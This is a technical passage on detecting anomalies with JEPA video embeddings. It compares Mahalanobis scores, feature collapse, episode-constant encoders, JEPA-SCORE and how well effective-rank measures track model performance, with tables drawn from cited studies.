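| 0.5 along a strong direction | 0.06 | 0.02 |
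| 5 along a strong direction | 5.6 | 1.77 |

The Euclidean score barely changes when an embedding shifts by five standard deviations along a low-variance direction. The Mahalanobis score weights a shift of five standard deviations equally in every direction, but it is less sensitive than the Euclidean score along high-variance directions. If the embeddings are isotropic, the two scores rank all inputs identically.

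Much like the Euclidean score, effective rank gives little weight to weak directions. Deleting ten of the ninety weak directions from the example spectrum lowers the effective rank only from 15.9 to 15.2.

### Evidence that anomalies show up in weak directions

Two studies from 2020 suggest that this blind spot matters, though both used classifiers trained on labelled photographs, not JEPAs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and sorted its 512 principal components from highest to lowest variance. Classification using only the first 9 components was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512. Using only components 10 to 512, it was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They then used photographs of house numbers as anomalies.

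Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, looked for defects in 15 kinds of industrial objects and materials. They took a network trained on ImageNet, fitted a Gaussian to its 272 features on pictures of undamaged items, and scored new pictures by their Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. Their low-variance group of principal components held the last 1% of the variance, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi's held about 30%.

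The table gives AUROC, the probability in percent that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50.

| Directions in the score | Kamoi and Kobayashi | Rippel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All, Mahalanobis | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| Strong only, Mahalanobis | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| Weak only, Mahalanobis | 94.1 | 96.1 |
| All, Euclidean | 89.3 | 82.9 |

In both studies, the weak directions alone did about as well as the full set. When Rippel and colleagues kept only the last 0.01% of the variance, about 16 directions on average, they still reached 89.6.

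A linear encoder suggests why. If the encoder multiplies an input direction by a gain $g$ and normal inputs vary along it with variance $v$, the eigenvalue is $g^2v$. A gain of 1 with a variance of 0.01 gives an eigenvalue of 0.01, and so does a gain of 0.1 with a variance of 1. An anomaly that changes the input by 1 moves the embedding by ten standard deviations in the first case and by one in the second. A small eigenvalue may belong to a sensitive direction along which normal data barely vary or to one that the encoder has nearly removed, and the spectrum of normal embeddings isn't enough to determine which.

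This makes it uncertain whether the results carry over to JEPAs. Rippel and colleagues' network had learned from over a million varied photographs in ImageNet to respond to changes that never occur among undamaged screws. They argue that such features are hard to learn from normal data alone, and a JEPA for surveillance might train only on normal footage. A regulariser such as SIGReg rewards the encoder for amplifying faint variation, but the encoder can't amplify variation that is absent from the footage.

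More recent work disagrees on what to do with the weak directions. *MaRS* (2026) examined residuals, the part of the features that a model of normal data leaves unexplained. Over 90% of their variance lay in under a third of the principal components, but relative to normal variation, the deviations of anomalous inputs were 1.64 times larger in the weak components than in the strong ones. This result is more relevant to JEPAs than results on raw features, because residuals are closer to a surprise score, though a ratio of 1.64 is modest.

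*ReMaD* (2026) instead discards the weak directions, because the Mahalanobis distance magnifies any noise they contain. For spectra with a thin tail, it keeps 99% of the variance, the same threshold that lowered Rippel and colleagues' AUROC by 3.3 points.

### Instability near zero

*ReMaD* raises a valid concern about zero and near-zero eigenvalues. The Mahalanobis distance is undefined if any eigenvalue is zero, and at least one always is when there are fewer normal samples than coordinates. Tiny eigenvalues are nearly as bad, because small errors in estimating them cause large errors in their weights.

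Suppose the embeddings of normal frames follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in 192 directions, and an operator estimates its covariance matrix from 400 independent frames. Random-matrix theory predicts that the smallest estimated eigenvalue will be about a tenth of the true value, so the Mahalanobis distance gives that direction about ten times the proper weight. The average squared distance of a new normal frame is then about 370 instead of 192. The textbook threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is near 240, so almost every normal frame would set off the alarm.

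Rippel and colleagues had this problem. They enlarged their training set with altered copies of the pictures and set a threshold that should have flagged 0.3% of undamaged items. With a small network, it flagged 13.5% using all directions, 5.8% without the weakest directions and 18.9% with only the weakest. With a larger network, it flagged 44.7%. Without the altered copies, the small network flagged 99.8%.

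A common remedy, which they also used, is shrinkage. It replaces the estimated matrix $\hat C$ with

$$(1-\rho)\,\hat C + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat C}{d}\,I ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. In the worked spectrum with $\rho = 0.1$, an eigenvalue of 0.01 becomes 0.0199, which halves its weight, and an eigenvalue of zero would become 0.0109. Shrinkage thus gives up some sensitivity to weak directions in exchange for stability. Setting the threshold on separate normal frames, instead of taking it from theory, repairs the false-alarm rate but not the distorted weights.

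Normal data are not enough to determine how many weak directions to keep. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière, 2023) compared several rules on the same industrial images, including one based on the ratio of successive eigenvalues and one based on a normality test. None matched the best choice in every category. A rule that used artificial defects worked better than the paper's new rule, which used only normal images.

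The Mahalanobis distance can also fail for reasons unrelated to small eigenvalues. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 58.2% for one image model and 31.3% for a similar one on the same test, and identifies the varying length of the feature vectors as a strong confounder.

To apply the idea to latent surprise, one would replace $z-\mu$ with the prediction error and $C$ with the covariance matrix of the errors on normal footage. The score would then give the most weight to the directions in which the model normally predicts well, regardless of their share of the embedding's variance.

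### Feature collapse in classifiers

No reweighting helps if an anomaly leaves the embedding where it was. In research on classifiers this failure goes by the name of feature collapse. As Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, explain, it occurs when a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones. The usual defence is to train an encoder $f$ so that, for any two inputs,

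$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes from causing large jumps. A linear encoder that drops a direction violates the lower bound.

One way to enforce the condition is to penalise the gradient of the network with respect to its input, but this makes training take much more computation. Limiting the size of each layer's weights takes less, but it works only for networks with residual connections. Zhang and colleagues add that a network that preserves input distances may still discard useful information.

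A video JEPA also can't fully satisfy the lower bound, because a continuous encoder that compresses 150,000 colour values into 192 numbers must map some different images to the same embedding. Where the bound does hold, it preserves differences caused by flickering leaves as much as those caused by forklifts, because it is based on pixel distance.

Feature collapse concerns unfamiliar inputs, so the spectrum of normal embeddings need not show it. The spectrum can also look collapsed when the embeddings are still useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Late in training, a classifier's features often cluster tightly around one point per category, which is called neural collapse. With ten categories, these points span only nine directions, the number at which Kamoi and Kobayashi made their split. *MahaVar* (2026) uses this structure for detection. A familiar input should be close to one category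 and far from the others, so its distances to the categories should vary more than those of an unfamiliar input.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that a training method called LogitNorm causes dimensional collapse in classifiers. LogitNorm divides the network's output scores by their overall length to curb overconfidence. They found that several singular values of the feature covariance matrix fell close to zero, and that unfamiliar inputs gathered near the origin. They traced the gathering to the length of the scores, which is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector. Their replacement, ELogitNorm, instead divides the scores by the average distance to the boundaries between categories, and its features have a more even spectrum.

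The comparison of methods used ImageNet, with the classifier's confidence in its top choice as the detection score. Anomalies are "near" if they resemble the training categories and "far" otherwise.

| Training | AUROC, near anomalies | AUROC, far anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| LogitNorm | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| ELogitNorm | 76.9 | 93.2 |

LogitNorm detected far anomalies better than standard training and near ones slightly worse. Ding and colleagues measured the spectra on a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, so the table doesn't pair each detection score with the rank of the same model. ELogitNorm also changed more than the spectrum, so the more even spectrum may not have caused the gain.

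## Can an embedding with a high effective rank still miss the event that matters?

The two warehouse encoders are a hypothetical counterexample, so they are weak evidence of what gradient descent produces. Trained models provide better evidence. In the simplest case, the two-ball scene, LeWorldModel spread its embeddings out, but the distances between them were almost unrelated to the red ball's movement.

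### Missing or merely faint

Zhu and colleagues trained two probes, which help show whether the red ball's position is missing from the embedding or only too faint to affect distances. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that can also read a position stored nonlinearly. They trained both on 50,000 embeddings and tested them on 5,000. The table compares the plain model with one trained with an extra loss, the auxiliary head described below.

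| Two-ball scene | Plain LeWorldModel | With auxiliary head |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, white ball | 0.423 | 0.325 |
| Distance correlation, red ball | −0.010 | 0.431 |
| Linear probe correlation, white ball | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Linear probe correlation, red ball | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| Nonlinear probe correlation, red ball | 0.058 | 0.9998 |
| Planning success, 4 steps ahead | 1.1% | 92.4% |
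| Planning success, 8 steps ahead | 0.0% | 62.1% |

The distance correlations come from a second measurement, so they differ slightly from the 0.40 and −0.0008 of the first. The plain model's embedding gives the white ball's position almost exactly, but neither probe can recover the red ball's, so that position is close to absent from the embedding.

Reacher and Cube also had distance correlations near zero, but a linear probe recovered the position of the tip of Reacher's arm with a correlation of 0.998 and the position of the cube with 0.994. Both positions are in the embedding but have little influence on overall distance. Distance correlation alone would not have distinguished these two models from the third.

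Zhu and colleagues used the spread of distances between the plain model's embeddings to infer that it had not collapsed, but they did not report its effective rank. Their study therefore shows that a model trained with SIGReg can omit a variable, but not how high the rank was when that happened. Replacing SIGReg with VISReg, a newer regulariser, did not reduce the omission.

### Why training does not correct it

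There is a theorem that rules out lazy encoders under ideal conditions. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, restate it from earlier work by Klindt and others. Suppose the scene has $d$ hidden variables, each standard normal, and each evolves as

$$x' = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the same for all of them. Suppose also that the embedding has exactly $d$ coordinates and follows an isotropic Gaussian exactly. Then the mean squared change between consecutive embeddings is at least $2(1-\rho)d$, and the only encoders that reach this minimum output a rotation of the true variables. Nothing goes missing.

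The equal $\rho$ matters. Suppose one variable, $a$, has a correlation of 0.95 between steps and another, $b$, has 0.8. A two-coordinate embedding that records both has a loss of $2(0.05) + 2(0.2) = 0.5$. Now replace $b$ with the rescaled square of $a$, $(a^2-1)/\sqrt2$. This coordinate has variance 1, is uncorrelated with $a$, and has a correlation of $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ between steps, so the loss drops to $0.1 + 0.195 = 0.295$. In both cases the covariance matrix is the identity and the effective rank is 2, but the second encoder has the lower loss even though it discards $b$.

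SIGReg would penalise that encoder because its embeddings lie on a parabola, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. The regulariser's weight determines whether the penalty outweighs the saving.

This argument doesn't fully explain the two-ball result. The embedding there has 128 coordinates. To fill them, an encoder that used only the white ball's two position coordinates would need increasingly complicated functions of its position, which are harder to predict. If the white ball followed the equation above with $\rho = 0.95$, the 128th function would have a correlation of only about 0.46 between steps. The red ball's position should be more predictable than that, at least for a predictor that knows the actions, so including it would lower the loss.

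The path of training may matter more than the minimum of the loss. Early on, the predictor has not learned what actions do, and the red ball's motion looks like noise. Suppose that at this stage it can forecast the white ball's position with an error of 0.1 and the red ball's with an error of 0.5, both as shares of variance. A coordinate that mixes the two, $\cos\theta$ times the white ball's position plus $\sin\theta$ times the red ball's, then has an error of

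$$0.1\cos^2\theta + 0.5\sin^2\theta = 0.1 + 0.4\sin^2\theta .$$

Gradient descent pushes $\theta$ towards zero, where the slope is also zero. Once no coordinate encodes the red ball, the predictor cannot learn how actions move it, so the ball never becomes predictable enough for the embedding to encode it again. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The auxiliary head

Their remedy gives the encoder a reason to keep the red ball. During training, a two-layer network, the auxiliary head, must recover the objects' bounding boxes from the embedding. Each box $b_i$ consists of a centre, a width and a height. Identical objects have no natural order, so the target sums a set of waves over them:

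$$y = \sum_i \big[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\big],$$

where the columns of $W$ are fixed frequencies. Swapping two balls leaves $y$ unchanged. The head's squared error enters the loss with a weight of 0.1, for the predicted embeddings as well as the encoded ones, and the head plays no part after training.

Even with the remedy, laziness began to return when the head was slightly deeper. The gain for the red ball also came with a small loss for the white one, whose distance correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.325.

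The main limitation for an alarm is that somebody has to choose the objects in advance. A warehouse operator could list forklifts and pedestrians, but the head would not train the embedding to encode a spanner on the conveyor belt.

### What stays constant through an episode

An encoder can also satisfy both loss terms by recording the scene's background. Sobal and colleagues showed in 2022 that an encoder that copies noise that stays fixed within an episode has zero prediction error and zero variance and covariance penalties (recounted in *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). In their experiment with three dots, a probe located the stationary dot with an error of 0.066. Its error was 0.277 for the dot controlled by the actions and 0.273 for a randomly moving dot, no better than guessing (0.235).

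Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to any regulariser that depends only on the distribution of single embeddings, which includes SIGReg and VICReg. Their construction has three steps:

1. Read from the frame something that is constant within an episode and varies continuously between episodes, such as the exact shade of the floor, and convert it into a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.
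2. Turn that number into a vector with the desired distribution. For 64 Gaussian coordinates, one could deal its decimal digits into 64 new uniform numbers and convert each into a normal variable.
3. Let the predictor copy its input.

The prediction error is zero because the embedding never changes within an episode, and the embeddings have exactly the distribution the regulariser requires. A real dataset has finitely many scenes, so the match can't be exact. But a normality test on a small batch would not detect the difference, as long as there are many more scenes than embeddings in the batch.

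For any encoder, the smallest achievable prediction error is at least the variance that remains in the next embedding once the full state of the scene and the action are known. Recording an object that moves unpredictably raises this lower bound, while recording the background does not. If an arm responds to its commands without any randomness, recording it doesn't raise the bound either, so the loss has several perfect solutions and the course of training determines which one emerges.

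In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the background dominated the embedding. They trained on DROID, about 75,000 recordings of real robot arms, each with a different scene, lighting and set of objects. In 15 runs that relied on SIGReg alone, they swapped the actions for those of another episode and measured how much the forecast changed. The relative change fell below 0.05 in every run, so the predictor nearly ignored the actions. Raising SIGReg's weight 16-fold only delayed the decline in planning from epoch 7 to epoch 48.

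The same study measured effective rank and planning for 16 training configurations. DROID has no simulator, so Zhang and colleagues scored how closely each planned path followed the human operator's, where 0% is an arm that does not move and 100% is a perfect match. Without SIGReg, the effective rank was between 1 and 14 out of 384, and planning scored worse than not moving. With SIGReg, the rank stayed high in every model, but the models trained with no further loss still scored about the same as a motionless arm. These models are the clearest case of passing the rank check and failing at the task, although each configuration had only one training run.

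In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rendered the same PushT recordings in either one background style or 24, with a single style for each recording. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 72.2% with one style to 9.1% with 24, even though the physics and actions were identical and SIGReg was used throughout. On TwoRoom, 36 styles lowered success from 88.5% to 53.2%. Success stayed at about 61% on Cube and at 100% on Reacher, so varied backgrounds do not always reduce success.

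### Splitting the covariance

Suppose an encoder assigns each episode one constant embedding, drawn from a 64-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Over many episodes, the covariance matrix approaches the identity and the effective rank approaches its maximum of 64. Within an episode the embedding never changes, so the covariance has rank 0 and the prediction error is 0. With 500 episodes of 100 frames, the measured effective rank would be about 60, because the 50,000 frames contain only 500 different embeddings.

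The covariance matrix of all the frames hides this because it adds two kinds of variation together. If $\mu_e$ is the average embedding of episode $e$ and $\mu$ is the overall average, then

$$C = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\mu_e-\mu)(\mu_e-\mu)^\top\big]}_{C_{\text{between}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_e\big[\operatorname{Cov}(z \mid e)\big]}_{C_{\text{within}}} .$$

$C_{\text{between}}$ describes how episodes differ from one another, and $C_{\text{within}}$ describes how frames differ within an episode. Computing $C_{\text{within}}$ involves subtracting each episode's average from its frames instead of the overall average. The share of variance within episodes is the trace of $C_{\text{within}}$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the trace of $C$. The table compares three hypothetical encoders with 64 coordinates.

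| Variance between episodes | Variance within episodes | Effective rank, all frames | Effective rank, within episodes | Share within episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every direction | none | 64 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in every direction | 0.05 in four directions | 64.0 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 in every direction | 0.7 in every direction | 64 | 64 | 70% |

All three look perfect in the usual check, but the first two would detect events within a recording poorly, because almost nothing that happens there changes the embedding.

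In Zhang and colleagues' models, 75% of the embeddings' variance was between episodes on DROID, compared with 28% on Cube, where the scene barely changes. In every run that relied on SIGReg alone and trained past epoch 50, the within-episode share had fallen to between 0.8% and 1.6%. A model that planned comparatively well in the same experiment had a within-episode share of only 12%, so a sensible threshold has to be based on a working model rather than a round number.

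A high share does not guarantee good planning either. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the encoder for any change between consecutive frames. At the strongest setting, the share within episodes rose to 92%, but the embeddings varied with things that did not help planning, and the planning result was −6%, worse than not moving.

Averaging over episodes can also mislead. If each of 500 episodes moved along its own random direction, $C_{\text{within}}$ would have an effective rank near 64 even though each episode had a rank of 1, so it helps to compute the rank for individual episodes as well as for $C_{\text{within}}$.

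The split would expose the warehouse encoder that recorded the shade of the floor, because one of its directions disappears from $C_{\text{within}}$. It would not expose the encoder that tracked the forklift behind the fence.

### Predicting the action

The loss that fixed the DROID models comes from an inverse-dynamics model, a small network that predicts the action taken between two consecutive frames from their embeddings. If the embedding is constant within an episode, the pair carries no information about the action beyond what can be inferred from the episode's identity. With actions scaled to variance 1, the prediction error can then hardly fall below 1. At a weight of 50, this term adds about 50 to the loss of the constant solution, whereas SIGReg, as Zhang and colleagues apply it, adds nothing.

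The inverse-dynamics loss greatly improved planning. In one comparison on DROID, the model with this loss scored 30.7%, while the best-regularised model without it scored −81%. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on PushT with 24 visual styles, the same kind of loss raised the success rate from 9.1% to 77.2%.

This loss has a narrower benefit for an alarm because it preserves what the actions control, and a fixed surveillance camera takes no actions. In Sobal and colleagues' experiment, the embedding trained with it kept the dot that the actions moved but lost the stationary one. A robot's embedding would likewise keep the robot's own arm but might lose a person who steps into the workspace.

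### Different outcomes, one embedding

An encoder can also lose information in just one part of the space of scenes. Suppose a robot can take either of two actions, $a_1$ or $a_2$, from the same position, and the two next frames look different. If the encoder gives both frames the same embedding, a predictor that outputs that embedding has zero error for both actions. Shi and colleagues prove that an inverse-dynamics model can't escape so easily. If the first action occurs with probability $p$ and actions have $d_a$ components, its mean squared error is at least

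$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d_a}\,\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert^2 .$$

If a single action component is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the best guess is 0 and the error is 1. The proof relies only on these two transitions, so it shows that forward prediction allows such a merger, not that training tends to produce one. The planning gains that Shi and colleagues report are consistent with fewer mergers, but an encoder that records less background would also produce them.

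Effective rank barely changes when an encoder merges a small set of different frames into one embedding. Suppose a healthy encoder's embeddings have variance 1 in each of 64 directions, and 1% of the frames show a forklift near the pedestrian lane. If the encoder instead gives all those frames the same embedding, at a typical distance from the centre, the effective rank drops only from 64 to 63.8, but no score based on embeddings can distinguish a forklift beside the lane from one inside it.

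Regularisers are nearly as insensitive to rare groups. In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) train a JEPA on the gene activity of single cells. They point out that SIGReg's statistic averages over the batch, so a rare group influences it only in proportion to its share. The statistic then squares the batch's deviation from a Gaussian, so if a group of 1% collapses completely and the rest stay Gaussian, the penalty is a ten-thousandth of the penalty for a collapse of the whole batch. SIGReg would protect night-time footage that makes up 1% of a training set about as weakly.

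### JEPA-SCORE: looking at one input at a time

A local failure calls for a local measure. The encoder's Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives at one input $x$, gives the change in the embedding for any small change in that input. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the encoder stretches or shrinks such changes along perpendicular directions. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, combine them into a score:

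$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \ln \sigma_k\big(J(x)\big).$$

They argue that in a successfully trained JEPA, this number estimates the logarithm of the data density at $x$, meaning how common inputs like $x$ were in training. A low value would then indicate that $x$ is an outlier.

Suppose, for example, that inputs are one-dimensional, with 90% spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% spread evenly between 1 and 2. An encoder whose outputs must spread evenly from 0 to 1 has to map the first group to 0.9 of the output range and the second group to 0.1. Its slope is therefore 0.9 for common inputs and 0.1 for rare ones. These slopes equal the input densities.

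In many dimensions, the product of the singular values replaces the slope. A high-dimensional Gaussian, suitably rescaled, lies close to the surface of a sphere and covers it evenly, so the output density is roughly constant, as in the example. The encoder also gives many different inputs the same embedding, and it could stretch some of these inputs more than others without changing the output density. The prediction loss resolves this ambiguity by making altered copies of one input share an embedding. Averaging over the copies then gives the density of the originals.

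The first step is only approximate at realistic embedding dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions, the log density varies from point to point with a standard deviation of about 9.8, and JEPA-SCORE leaves this variation out.

#### Results

On synthetic data with a known density, Balestriero and colleagues found correlations of 0.64 to 0.94 between the score and the true log density. The correlation usually rose with the number of samples, but with 256 input dimensions it was 0.82 for 512 samples and 0.76 for 4,096.

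They then computed the score for 5,000 images per dataset with large pretrained models, including I-JEPA. Handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies scored lower than ImageNet photographs, and the gap was clearest for models with larger training sets. Within ImageNet's bird categories, flying birds scored high and sitting birds scored low. These results are qualitative and include no detection rates, so they can't show how the score compares with Mahalanobis distance or latent surprise.

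Karin and colleagues tested the score by mixing immune cells exposed to a signalling protein into a larger set of resting cells, as 1% to 10% of the total, and withholding the labels from training. They report that the score picks out the exposed cells and tracks how strongly they responded. But across cell types, the score mostly followed how common each type was in the dataset, so they compare cells only within one type. A video alarm would probably need the same restriction, with separate baselines for each camera and time of day.

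#### Cost

The Jacobian for one LeWorldModel frame has 192 rows and about 150,000 columns, or 29 million numbers, which take up 116 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Computing it in the usual way takes 192 backward passes through the encoder, while latent surprise needs none. Karin and colleagues kept their encoder to two layers partly to limit this computation. They estimate that a transformer with over 100 million parameters would need roughly 2,000 times as much computation per input as their own model. JEPA-SCORE is therefore better suited to auditing a sample of frames than to monitoring a live feed.

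#### What the score assumes

The derivation assumes that training has minimised the JEPA loss, so that the embeddings are Gaussian and altered copies of an input have matching embeddings. Karin and colleagues found that the score weakened when they replaced SIGReg with VICReg, which constrains only variances and covariances. Their data also violate the assumptions in several other ways, so they treat the score as a relative ranking, not as a probability.

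The score sums the logarithms of the singular values, so directions the encoder has lost can dominate it. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, Karin and colleagues raise every singular value below $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$. If one singular value falls from 1 to zero, the score drops by 16.1, as much as if all 192 had shrunk by 8%. A low score can mean that the input is rare or that the encoder has collapsed around it. The two often coincide, because a Gaussian target leads the encoder to shrink differences wherever training data were scarce. Listing the singular values, or counting those above a threshold, makes local collapse easier to recognise.

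A slow-feature encoder is harder to detect because it can meet all the theory's assumptions, with Gaussian embeddings and zero prediction error. The theory still holds, but the "original" whose density the score estimates is now the background, and everything that moves counts as an alteration of it. Such a score would measure how common the warehouse aisle is, and it would not change when a forklift swerved into the pedestrian lane.

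## How well does effective rank track performance in practice?

Some encoders pass every spectral check but miss an important event. The checks could still be useful if models with higher effective rank usually perform better. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classification, and the results depend heavily on which models they compare.

### RankMe's original test

Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe for choosing training settings without labels. Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled data, but designers usually tune them by training a linear classifier on the finished embeddings, which requires a labelled dataset. With RankMe, they instead choose the model with the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues based this on Cover's theorem (1965), which implies that a flat boundary can separate groups of points more easily when the points span more directions.

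To test the idea, they trained 110 models on ImageNet with five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. For each method, they varied settings such as the learning rate and the weights of the loss terms. They measured the rank of the projector's output, trained classifiers on the encoder's output, and tested those classifiers on ImageNet and ten other image datasets.

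Within a single method, higher rank went with higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. The curves looked much the same when the linear classifier was replaced with a small neural network or with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the closest embeddings. The nearest-neighbour result is more relevant to an alarm, because that classifier relies on distances and a surprise score is a distance.

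Garrido and colleagues concluded that a high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. A few degenerate models had full rank and poor accuracy, and on a collection of car photographs the best VICReg model did not have the highest rank. They also advised against using RankMe to compare different training methods, because other things also affect accuracy. However, narrow tasks don't always require a high rank, as the results of Fu and colleagues' low-rank LeWAM on Cube show.

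The design of the experiment favoured the claim. Garrido and colleagues varied settings that act directly on the rank, such as the weight of the anti-collapse terms, so many of their weaker models were probably weak because they had partly collapsed. Rank is good at detecting partial collapse. The experiment is less informative about models that are weak for other reasons.

### Supervised models and damaged graphs

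In 2023, Tsitsulin and colleagues tested the measures on public models trained on labelled images. They compared each measure with the models' accuracy using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the measure ranks the models in the same order as accuracy, −1 if it reverses the order, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

With over 30 models and embeddings of the ImageNet training images, several measures predicted accuracy, including NESum and the $\alpha$-ReQ exponent. With over 1,000 models and the smaller validation set, most correlations with accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Only those for NESum, the stable rank and self-clustering remained significant. Self-clustering is 1 if all embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they spread evenly over a sphere. RankMe did not predict accuracy in either case, even when divided by the number of coordinates. Tsitsulin and colleagues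 attribute the drop to the many weak models in the larger collection and to unstable estimates from fewer images.

They also kept the model fixed and damaged its data. The model, DeepWalk, gives each node of a network, such as a paper in a citation network, its own embedding. They deleted links at random in two ways, one of which kept the network connected. A useful measure should track a classifier's accuracy under both kinds of damage. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy over nine networks.

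| Measure | Links deleted freely | Network kept connected |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| Stable rank | 0.56 | −0.46 |
| NESum | 0.49 | −0.71 |
| $\alpha$-ReQ exponent | −0.50 | 0.48 |
| Self-clustering | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The relationship between embedding quality and every measure of the spectrum changed sign from the first kind of damage to the second. A falling rank meant worse embeddings under the first kind, but drawing the same conclusion under the second would have been wrong.

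Coherence, which measures how strongly a few individual inputs or coordinates dominate the principal directions, clearly tracked performance best, but it is hard to estimate. On ImageNet, the estimate from a sample of 65,536 images was less than half the value that Tsitsulin and colleagues obtained from the full training set.

### A comparison of 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, computing seven label-free measures for 260 pretrained vision models. They first tested the measures on artificial spectra that exactly follow the power law of $\alpha$-ReQ, to see how the measures respond to the shape of the spectrum alone.

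RankMe and NESum are both largest for a flat spectrum, but NESum drops much faster as the spectrum tilts. For example, with 1,000 coordinates and $\alpha = 0.5$, RankMe is about 96% of its maximum and NESum about 6%. Unlike NESum, the condition number responds little near a flat spectrum and strongly at the extremes.

With the same $\alpha$ but 5,000 coordinates, NESum falls to about 3% of its maximum, so dividing a measure by the number of coordinates does not make a narrow model comparable with a wide one.

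For the real models, they fitted a linear classifier on each of six image collections and correlated its accuracy with each measure. They also included intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers it takes to specify a point on the possibly curved surface where the embeddings lie. The estimate uses each point's distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the surface has $m$ dimensions and the points are locally uniform, then

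$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-m}.$$

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, about one point in a thousand does. Fitting the dimension $m$ to the observed ratios of these two distances gives the intrinsic dimension.

The table shows the main correlations with accuracy. The fourth column gives the lowest and highest values among four architectures: the Vision Transformer and three families of convolutional networks (ResNet, ConvNeXT and RegNet).

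| Image collection | Intrinsic dimension, all models | RankMe, all models | RankMe, within one architecture | NESum, self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.52 |
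| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.37 |

Intrinsic dimension was the only measure whose correlation with classification performance was significant and had the same sign on all six collections. The correlation was negative, so models whose embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional surface tended to classify better. It held on five of the six collections when Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters. It was much weaker for scenes and satellite images than for objects, and for ResNets it was significant on only two collections.

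The other measures did worse over the whole set. On three collections, among models with an $\alpha$-ReQ exponent below 1, accuracy fell as the exponent rose towards 1, which contradicts the idea that an exponent near 1 is best. The condition number seemed to predict accuracy on four collections, but most of this link disappeared with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the link to the formula that fits the linear classifier, which is sensitive to the condition number. RankMe did somewhat better with nearest neighbours than with the linear classifier, at 0.31 to 0.56.

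#### Architecture and width

RankMe correlated weakly with performance across all 260 models but strongly within each architecture, where the correlation was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and image collection. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these measures to rank models of different architectures together.

However, RankMe's success within an architecture may reflect model size more than collapse. Larger models in a family tend to have wider embeddings and to classify better, and a wider embedding allows a higher RankMe. With RankMe divided by the number of coordinates, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. Division probably overcorrects, because it penalises wide models on the artificial spectra. Even so, the correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 are poor evidence that, between two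 models of the same width, the model with the higher effective rank is better.

#### Training objective

The 32 self-supervised models are the closest to JEPAs. For them, NESum was significant on all six collections, while RankMe was significant only on Places-365 and EuroSAT, even though Garrido and colleagues developed it for self-supervised models. This may be because the 32 models come from different training methods, which Garrido and colleagues warned against comparing with RankMe, and because Arputharaj and colleagues measured the encoder's output instead of the projector's.

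Self-clustering was also a strong predictor for this group, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.91 on every collection except EuroSAT. Less clustering went with better accuracy here, but with worse accuracy in the graph experiments. Self-clustering did not predict accuracy for the 209 supervised models. Each of these measures seems to need separate calibration for each kind of model.

#### Detecting collapse without measuring quality

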